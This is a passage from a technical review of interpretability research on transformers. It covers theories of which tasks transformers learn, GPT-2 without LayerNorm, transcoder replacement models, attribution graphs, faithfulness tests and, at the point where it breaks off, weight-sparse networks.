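The 19 tasks include majority and parity, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, and finding paths in graphs. Theorists had not worked out every prediction, so Altabaa and colleagues proved the missing ones themselves. They then ran three experiments:

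1. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on one task at a time and tested them on new inputs of the same length, up to size 256.
2. They trained transformers on inputs up to size 32 and tested them up to size 256. They tried three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, 27 configurations in all.
3. They gave five pretrained language models a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off, and tested them up to size 128.

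For most tasks, a run succeeded if the model got at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. One successful run was enough for a task to count as easy, so the grading is generous. Sparse parity, which asks for the parity of two or three fixed positions that the model has to discover, counted as easy in the first experiment even though at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 up.

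The table shows how many predictions were right. For comparison, the last row shows how many would be right if one called every task hard.

| Theory | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
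| "Hard" every time | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Sensitivity applies only to some of the tasks. Of the other six theories, only C-RASP clearly beat the constant guess in both experiments with small transformers, and no theory beat the constant guess for language models. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop BAPO, which did no better than AC⁰, so the results don't suggest that they favoured it.

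C-RASP's result on longer inputs agrees with earlier work. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers generalised to longer inputs on the tasks for which the researchers had found a suitable C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP "highly predictive" of such generalisation. One result in the new test also suggests how transformers generalise. A C-RASP program can check a string with one type of bracket by counting the opening and closing brackets. Only one of the 27 configurations generalised on this task. It had no positional encoding, like the transformers that C-RASP programs compile into, but only one of its five runs succeeded.

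### Two omissions that caused wrong predictions

Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all predict that majority is hard, and all three assume hard attention. The small transformers learned majority at every size and generalised from inputs of up to 32 bits to inputs of 256. Soft attention makes the task simple because a head that attends equally to every position returns the average of the bits, which is 0.6 for 1 0 1 1 0, and the model only has to compare this with one half. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) points out that one layer with one head is enough. The prediction is therefore wrong because the three models omit soft attention.

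C-RASP fails on k-hop induction. One hop is what an induction head does: find the most recent earlier copy of the current symbol and move to the symbol after it. In the sequence

a c d a b d

the last symbol is "d". The previous "d" is in third place, so one hop leads to the "a" in fourth place. A second hop goes from there to the previous "a", in first place, and on to "c". Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do even one hop if there are at least four symbols, the number they used in the experiments. But the small transformers learned one hop at every size, and five of the 27 configurations generalised to size 256.

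The researchers attribute this error to attention in C-RASP being unable to depend on content. That is right in general, but with only four symbols a program could keep a separate count for each one. The harder part here seems to be finding the *latest* copy, because a uniform average gives every position the same weight.

Another of their tasks isolates content. The input is a list of 2ᵐ keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, followed by one of the keys, and the model has to return that key's value. A single softmax head can do this with a residual stream of m + 2 dimensions, because the query matches the right key much better than the others. A uniform average can't depend on the query, so the counts have to hold enough information to answer *any* query. With L = 2ᵐ keys there are 2ᴸ possible lists of values, and each count takes at most L + 1 values. A program with s counts can tell all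 the lists apart only if

(L + 1)ˢ ≥ 2ᴸ, so s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1).

For m = 20, the softmax head needs 22 dimensions, while a C-RASP program needs more than 52,000 counts. Theorists had already proved that C-RASP can imitate any transformer with fixed numerical precision. That result doesn't show that averaging is enough, because the imitation keeps separate counts for every possible query, and the new proof shows that the number of counts must grow exponentially with m.

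In the matching experiment, transformers with softmax attention reached 100% accuracy in every run for m from 2 to 6. With uniform attention, accuracy fell to about 55% at m = 6, where guessing gives 50%. The proof doesn't fully explain this drop. For 64 keys, it requires only 11 counts and a simple program uses 64, but the larger of the two models had a width of 256. The model with uniform attention was probably wide enough for a solution that training didn't find.

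### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

Across all seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right in the first experiment, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of this gap arises because more tasks turned out hard than easy, which favours "hard" predictions. But an "easy" prediction is also weaker evidence about a trained model, because it often comes from weights or a program that a theorist designed by hand and that training may never find. In TC⁰ and MPC, "easy" can mean only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. Theorists have proved that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate a transformer, but not that a transformer can do everything such a circuit can. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a group of tasks that all lie in TC⁰, although transformers generalise to longer inputs much better on some of them than on others.

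However, correctly predicting that a task is hard for transformers doesn't show that a theory explains why it is hard. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all predict that transformers can't compute parity, and the small transformers did fail, but they couldn't even fit their training data. With 65,536 eight-bit training examples, the five runs got only 50–59% right on the training examples they were tested on. There are only 256 distinct eight-bit strings, so a model could have solved the task with a small lookup table.

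Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that a transformer with four layers and softmax attention can compute parity for inputs of any length, while one layer is not enough. The failed models also had four layers but used a different positional encoding, so the obstacle was most likely in training rather than in what the architecture can compute.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proposed an explanation for why transformers have trouble learning functions such as parity, which is the basis of the Sensitivity theory. A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For parity of n bits it is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it grows only as √n, because a flip matters only when the vote is close. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer's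 output is as sensitive to its input as parity is, it is also very sensitive to its weights. On long inputs, a tiny change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity usually produces a very different function. Good solutions therefore sit in narrow, steep-sided valleys of the loss, which are difficult for gradient descent to find.

Altabaa and colleagues suspect that this comes closest to the real cause. It fits the failure to learn the training data, but the theorem describes what happens as inputs become very long, so it doesn't directly explain a failure at eight bits.

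Other correct predictions have the same problem. C-RASP correctly predicts that two and three hops are hard, but for the same reason it wrongly predicts that one hop is hard. Star-free and C-RASP both predict that checking whether a given connection appears in a list of a graph's connections is hard. The small transformers failed at this when the researchers marked only their final answers. When the researchers put the question before the list and also marked the answer for each connection, the models succeeded at every size except 128, where the best run just missed the threshold. More training data also improved binary addition. In these experiments, "hard" often means "not learned with this training method", which a theory of what transformers can compute isn't meant to predict.

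The theories also leave out how positional encoding affects what a model learns. Models generalised to longer inputs on one-hop induction when they used relative encodings, which represent the distance between two positions, but on the bracket task they did so only without positional encoding. No single encoding worked for every task.

### Pretrained language models

The five language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, they reliably solved only two kinds of task at size 128: checking whether all or any of the bits are 1, and checking whether a connection is in a list. The small transformers had failed at the second kind but had learned majority, position lookup and one hop of induction. The language models failed all three of those tasks at size 128.

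| Task | Star-free | C-RASP | BAPO | Small transformers, same length | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | hard | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| Parity | hard | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Looking up a position | hard | hard | easy | easy | hard |
| One hop | easy | hard | easy | easy | hard |
| Two hops | easy | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Finding a connection | hard | hard | easy | hard | easy |

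The failure at one hop is compatible with the evidence that language models contain induction heads. The task requires finding the *latest* match in a long sequence of only four symbols, where each symbol has dozens of earlier copies. An induction head that spreads its attention over all of these copies would often give the wrong answer.

The models in this comparison differ in more than size. Each small transformer was trained on a single task with up to 65,536 examples, while the language models were given a description in words and three examples. The two groups also differ in tokenisation, training data and later fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. This doesn't contradict the theories, because they describe a single pass through the network.

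The results are a particular problem for BAPO, which Schnabel and colleagues designed to explain failures of language models. In their own experiments, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did well on BAPO-easy tasks and failed on fairly small BAPO-hard ones. In the new test, language models failed at majority, as BAPO predicts. But they also failed to look up a position in a long list, which is among the easiest tasks under BAPO because it requires only one token from the first part of the input. Limited communication may still contribute to some failures, but it doesn't explain the failure at lookup.

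### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Researchers can also test an omission by removing the omitted part from the full model and checking whether the model still works. One such part is LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues left out of their equations in 2021. Every step of LayerNorm can merge into the next matrix except the division by the vector's spread, which varies with the input. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced this spread in GPT-2 small with a fixed average value.

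Making this change to every LayerNorm step at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim changed one step at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but then recovered. The whole process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor. On web text, the final model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

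Baroni, Schaeffer, Heimersheim and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in 2025. The table shows how much higher each model's loss was without LayerNorm than in its best version with LayerNorm, either the original model or a control with extra training.

| Model | Web text | Filtered Pile | Full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.142 |
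| Large | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.218 |
| XL | 0.025 | 0.025 | 128 |

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 on the full Pile, compared with 2.4 for the original, although its median loss barely changed. A very small number of texts caused the increase. The problem disappears on the filtered version of the Pile, which leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in the web text used for fine-tuning, such as certain control characters. So the model can do without LayerNorm on ordinary text but can fail badly on rare inputs. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the smaller gaps in loss, which suggests that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit.

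These experiments show that, once trained, a language model of this kind needs very little from LayerNorm's nonlinearity to predict ordinary text. They don't show that it could have learned without LayerNorm, which mainly serves to stabilise training, or that the original GPT-2 makes no use of it. Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct contribution to a logit by keeping LayerNorm's scale fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average effect, so it is risky to simply ignore LayerNorm there. In the model without LayerNorm the estimate is exact, which is a good reason to study that model.

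Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning also changed how the models work. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which affect all the logits about equally and adjust the model's confidence through LayerNorm. Ablating the three strongest raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the altered model, which was overconfident. The vector at the first token also grows to nearly ten times the length of the others in the original model, but stays about as long as the rest in the altered one.

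An explanation of the altered model may therefore be wrong about the original, at least where confidence or the first token is involved. In the 2024 paper, Heimersheim thought that findings might transfer from one to the other, but didn't test this. In the 2025 paper, Heimersheim and four others recommend caution about using the altered model in place of the original.

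## Simplified copies of trained models

GPT-2 without LayerNorm is one simplified copy of a trained model. Researchers also make such copies by compressing a model's internal vectors or by replacing whole layers with parts that are easier to interpret. They fit these copies to the original, so a close match on familiar text is expected. It is much less certain that a copy behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs, or that it reaches its outputs by the same steps.

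### Compressing a model that matches brackets

Friedman and colleagues tested the first of these doubts on two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings had 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. The trained models seem to do this in two steps. The first attention layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

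The researchers simplified the second layer's only attention head in three ways:

- With singular value decomposition (SVD), they kept only the few directions in which the head's keys and queries vary most.
- With clustering, they replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- With one-hot attention, they gave all of the head's attention to the position with the highest score.

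The first two methods depend on data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training strings. They then compared each copy with the original on several kinds of new string.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Copies made with SVD or clustering | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns with different bracket types | perfect | close match | close match |
| New patterns | nearly perfect | clearly worse match | close match |
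| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | clearly worse match | diverges, slightly more accurate |

On familiar patterns, an SVD copy with only four dimensions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. Someone who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions explain the head. On new patterns, the same kind of copy often failed where the original succeeded, making the model look worse at generalising than it is. A copy with one-hot attention made the model look slightly better at generalising than it is.

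The gap arises because SVD keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that matter most for the task. In an invented example, one coordinate of each key is +3 at odd depths and −3 at even depths, and another is +0.5 at depth 3 and −0.5 at depth 5. The first coordinate accounts for 9/9.25, or 97%, of the variance, so SVD keeps it and drops the second. When a string has only one open bracket at an odd depth, the copy still finds it, but when brackets are open at both depths 3 and 5, the copy can't distinguish them.

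The errors of the real models fit this explanation. The compressed keys captured coarse properties such as whether a depth is odd or even. When the original model was wrong, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low, and so did an SVD copy with eight dimensions. But at depths 11 and 12, the copy failed in cases that the original got right. Fitting the copy to more varied strings might reduce this difference, but it would not preserve a feature that is important but weak, and a researcher can't always know in advance which new inputs will matter.

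Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They applied SVD to one attention head at a time and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original predicted correctly. The prediction consistently changed more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. They saw no gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code helps predict which bracket comes next.

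The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for whitespace and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters. In the worst case, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. That head appears to be an induction head, and its copying works on more kinds of text than a compressed view of it suggests.

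The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might worsen the mismatch.

### Replacing the MLP layers

A more ambitious kind of copy replaces all of a model's MLP layers, where path expansion stops, with transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature drives a later one by multiplying vectors. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used this method to trace circuits.

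Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended it at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later MLP outputs as well as to that of their own layer. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ), and then ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

The vector a_ℓ lists how active each feature is, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The matrices E and D hold the directions that the features read and write, and ŷ_ℓ is the MLP layer's predicted output. Training penalises active features and the squared error of ŷ_ℓ. The researchers trained simplified copies of an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku this way.

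| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The strictest test replaces every MLP layer with the transcoder and runs the resulting replacement model on its own. Small errors in early layers then change the input to later ones and can build up. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. To leave out easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The figure therefore doesn't measure the match rate on ordinary text, although Barez and colleagues quote it as the rate on prompts from the Pile.

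### What an error term does

A replacement that fails half the time on such tokens is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps and the outputs of its MLP layers.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
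3. They fix the attention patterns and the divisors at their saved values.
4. At every layer and token position, they add an error term, which is the MLP layer's real output minus the transcoder's prediction.

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt, however bad the transcoder is. They restore the correct output without explaining any of it. If one component of an MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. If a useless transcoder always predicted 0, the error term would be 10 and the total would still be correct.

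The match also holds only for the prompt on which the researchers measured the errors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. On a slightly different prompt, the MLP layer might output 12 and the transcoder 8, and adding the old error term of 3 to the transcoder's output would give 11 instead of 12.

### Attribution graphs

Once the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the one that decides whether a feature is active. The input to each feature is therefore a plain sum, and one can list what contributed to it. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

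A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node ends there.

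A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The researchers prune the less influential nodes and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The pruned graph has a path from each of the last three words. Features for "Digital" drive features that promote an acronym with a D in the right place, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. Together, these acronym features raise the logit of "DAG".

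The graph explains the local replacement model, but it is still only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues set the features for one word to the negative of their normal value, inserted the result into the original model's MLP outputs, and recorded the downstream effects. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

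Testing on the original model matters because, as *DifFRACT* (2026) explains in applying the method to an image generator, a test in the replacement would agree with the graph by definition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about a well-known test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which replacing a Texas feature with a California one led the model to answer "Sacramento". The features came from the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so the test was partly independent of the copy.

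The experiments are only partly independent of the graph. If feature A has an arrow straight to feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the attention patterns are held fixed in the original model too and the effect comes from multiplying the same vectors. The indirect effects are more informative. If the graph has A driving B, B driving C, and C promoting a word, the experiment tests how suppressing A affects C and the word. The researchers also chose the range of layers in which an intervention had the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push features well below zero, which they suspect is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

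### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score to measure how much of a graph is explained. The score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest starts in error nodes. The shares explained at each step multiply along a path, so if 80% of an output's input comes from features, and 75% of those features' input comes from tokens, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

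One of their example graphs traces why the 18-layer model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". It scores 0.61, so 39% of the influence starts in error nodes. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the score for the same prompt is 0.37. The share from error nodes varies a lot between prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. As with the bracket models, the copy was least informative on unusual input.

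The replacement score does not measure whether the explained part is right. To test this, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects in the original model with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify features that matter, although individual arrows could still easily be wrong.

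The researchers also applied the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers the effects diverged, especially in size. The researchers suspect the cause is the replacement's fixed normalisation divisors. So a simplification that barely affects a model's loss on ordinary text can still matter for predicting how the model responds to a change.

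### Restoring the reasons for attention

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves them unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is what an induction head does, but the attribution graph shows only that features for the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, not why the model attended to the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their graphs were essentially useless in many such cases, and that the 2021 analysis of two-layer models had explained more.

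Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored the missing part. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions. If one writes each of these vectors as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the current position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the position the head might attend to. The largest terms show which pairs of features caused the head to attend to that position. Elhage and colleagues used the same expansion in 2021, with tokens instead of learned features.

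The researchers also needed to know which attention heads contributed to each arrow of a graph. With transcoders, an arrow can skip many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer, and calculated how much each head contributed to it. However, arrows through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may be accurate only very close to the prompt studied.

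In the "Aunt Sally" example, they found both halves of the induction circuit:

- One group of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes a feature meaning that the last word was "Aunt".
- Another group attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", partly because these heads look for any name and partly because they look for the name of an aunt or uncle.

Haiku follows the same overall plan as the toy model, but the matching is less abstract. The previous-token head in the two-layer model attends by position and ignores the words, whereas in Haiku, features for first names at "Sally" interact with features for titles at "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, so it doesn't show how much position also contributes.

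The researchers tested the second half by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on where the relevant heads attended. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers stopped other heads from adjusting their attention, which suggests that later heads act as backups.

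Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, another does so when they don't, and the answer depends on which set is active. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the natural guess that Haiku first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one stated.

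The method doesn't automatically find the positions that received little of a head's attention because others scored higher, and it still leaves error terms. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the researchers found that heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, but error terms hid how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

Other researchers have simplified the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports replacing both the attention and MLP layers in a two-layer transformer and recovering an induction circuit, though the model was too weak to show much else. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. To account for 90% of the attention behind an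 arrow in their graphs, they needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. But the graphs describe the retrained GPT-2, which may work differently from the original.

### The right output by a different mechanism

Suppose a transcoder had no reconstruction error at all on its training data. It could still be wrong about how the model works, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The layer to explain computes the absolute value of each number in its input exactly, with two ReLU neurons per number. Most of the inputs are random and sparse, and a transcoder trained on them finds the right features. Olah then made one particular input common in the training data. This input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The real layer treats p like any other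 input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it:

y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature outputs p when the input is p, because p·p = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1. The special solution needs only one active feature for this input, compared with three for the ordinary solution, so the penalty on active features favours memorising. The next table compares the first three outputs of the real layer with those of the special feature alone.

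| First three inputs | Real layer | Special feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last row is not a problem, because the transcoder still has other features for such inputs. The problem is in the second row, where lowering the first input lowers all three outputs when it should affect only the first. On p itself, the transcoder's output is exactly right, but its explanation is false because it presents three independent calculations as the recognition of one memorised pattern. In Olah's experiment, making p 5% of the training data was enough to produce such a feature.

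A layer's Jacobian reveals the difference. This is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are

real layer: (1 0 0), (0 1 0), (0 0 1)

special feature: (1 1 1), (1 1 1), (1 1 1).

Their cosine similarity is 3 / (√3 × 3) = 0.58. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real one, the memorising feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly off. Olah calls the note very preliminary and warns that superposition probably blurs the Jacobians of real models, so matching them perfectly may not be the right goal.

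Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a conference in 2026, demonstrates this on a small network with weights set by hand. The network computes whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder can instead detect whole combinations of a, b, c and d in the first layer and write the final answer into the second layer's output. It gets all 16 possible inputs right with no active features in the second layer, so its graph shows one step instead of the network's two.

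Training favours this because an active feature can write to more layers with little extra penalty, while a new feature in a later layer incurs the full penalty. A network with only 16 inputs makes memorising unusually easy, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in language models. However, the researchers found that the two kinds of transcoder can give different accounts of the same behaviour. Google's Gemma 2 2B correctly continues a passage of a standard software licence with "sell". A cross-layer transcoder made this look like pure memorisation. Transcoders for single layers also found a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing it changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling". The true circuit is unknown, but this result is evidence that the model uses a step that the cross-layer graph leaves out.

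Ameisen and colleagues had seen the same trade-off. When their model completed an analogy about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made only of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into features in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other.

### Measurements of faithfulness in 2026

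In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured Jacobians in real language models. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real one was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from what they call neuron features, which read and write almost the same directions as one of the model's own neurons. The similarity was about 0.3 with these features alone and about 0.05 with all the others together.

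Neuron features are also the ones that appear reliably across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 counting positive and negative activations separately. In some of the transcoders, many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting points. It is hard to argue that the model itself uses a feature that depends on the random seed.

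This fits the evidence that many neurons in recent language models are easier to interpret than researchers assumed, and it raises the question of whether transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only a model's strongest neurons gave a worse copy than using a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but then they added one trained linear correction per layer. With the corrections, the neuron copy's predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoder copy's were, even though the neuron copy reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they trained the correction partly to match the original's predictions, but it still shows that a more accurate reconstruction doesn't always make a better replacement.

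Transcoders may still separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each had several meanings were active, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents these cleaner features. Their Jacobian results also cover only small changes to the input. Their check on cross-layer transcoders was preliminary. In it, the features that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least.

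A network with known features allows a more direct test. In the artificial network of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the directions that transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, compared with 0.465 for those of a sparse autoencoder. Predicting a layer's output from its input evidently recovers more of the mechanism than reconstructing the output from itself, but the transcoder's directions are still far from an exact match, even in this controlled setting.

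Matching a model's outputs is the easiest test for a simplified copy to pass. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the same most probable token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own task prompts. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition does not explain why it found no circuit for extracting information at that size. This doesn't follow, because a transcoder can reproduce an output perfectly through different steps, as Olah's example shows.

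## Sparse networks linked to dense ones

Researchers fit transcoders to models that are already trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models to be easy to interpret, then tried to link such a model to an ordinary one.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron has connections to every dimension of the residual stream. A computation can then spread over many neurons, especially if features are in superposition. Gao and colleagues allowed each neuron only a few connections. Their models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. Each training step has two parts:

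1. The optimiser updates all the weights as usual.
2. In every weight matrix, only the entries with the largest absolute values survive, and the rest become zero.

For example, if the rule keeps half the entries, the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the kept weights. The model starts out dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

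The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. They left one part dense, a table of bigram scores added to the logits, so that the sparse weights would not have to store those scores.

### Pruning out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes in the model that could still do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single dimension of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.

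Every node i gets a number τᵢ, and the node stays in the circuit if τᵢ is positive. Otherwise its activation is fixed at its average over the training data. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. Keeping or dropping a node is a jump with no slope to follow, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. They usually pruned to a loss of 0.15, at which the correct answer gets a probability of about 86% on a geometric average.

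A circuit that reaches this loss with everything else frozen is sufficient for the task in the mean-ablation sense. To test whether it is also necessary, the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model running, and performance collapsed. They then pruned a dense model that had the same loss on Python code. Its circuits had about 16 times as many edges as the sparse model's, averaged over the tasks.

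### Closing a quotation

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. In one sparse model, the circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening quote and the bracket before it form a single token, either (" or ('.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotes. It is positive for both opening tokens.
2. Another neuron in that layer records the type. It is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
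3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
4. The head copies the type to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of the double quote, and a negative one that of the single quote.

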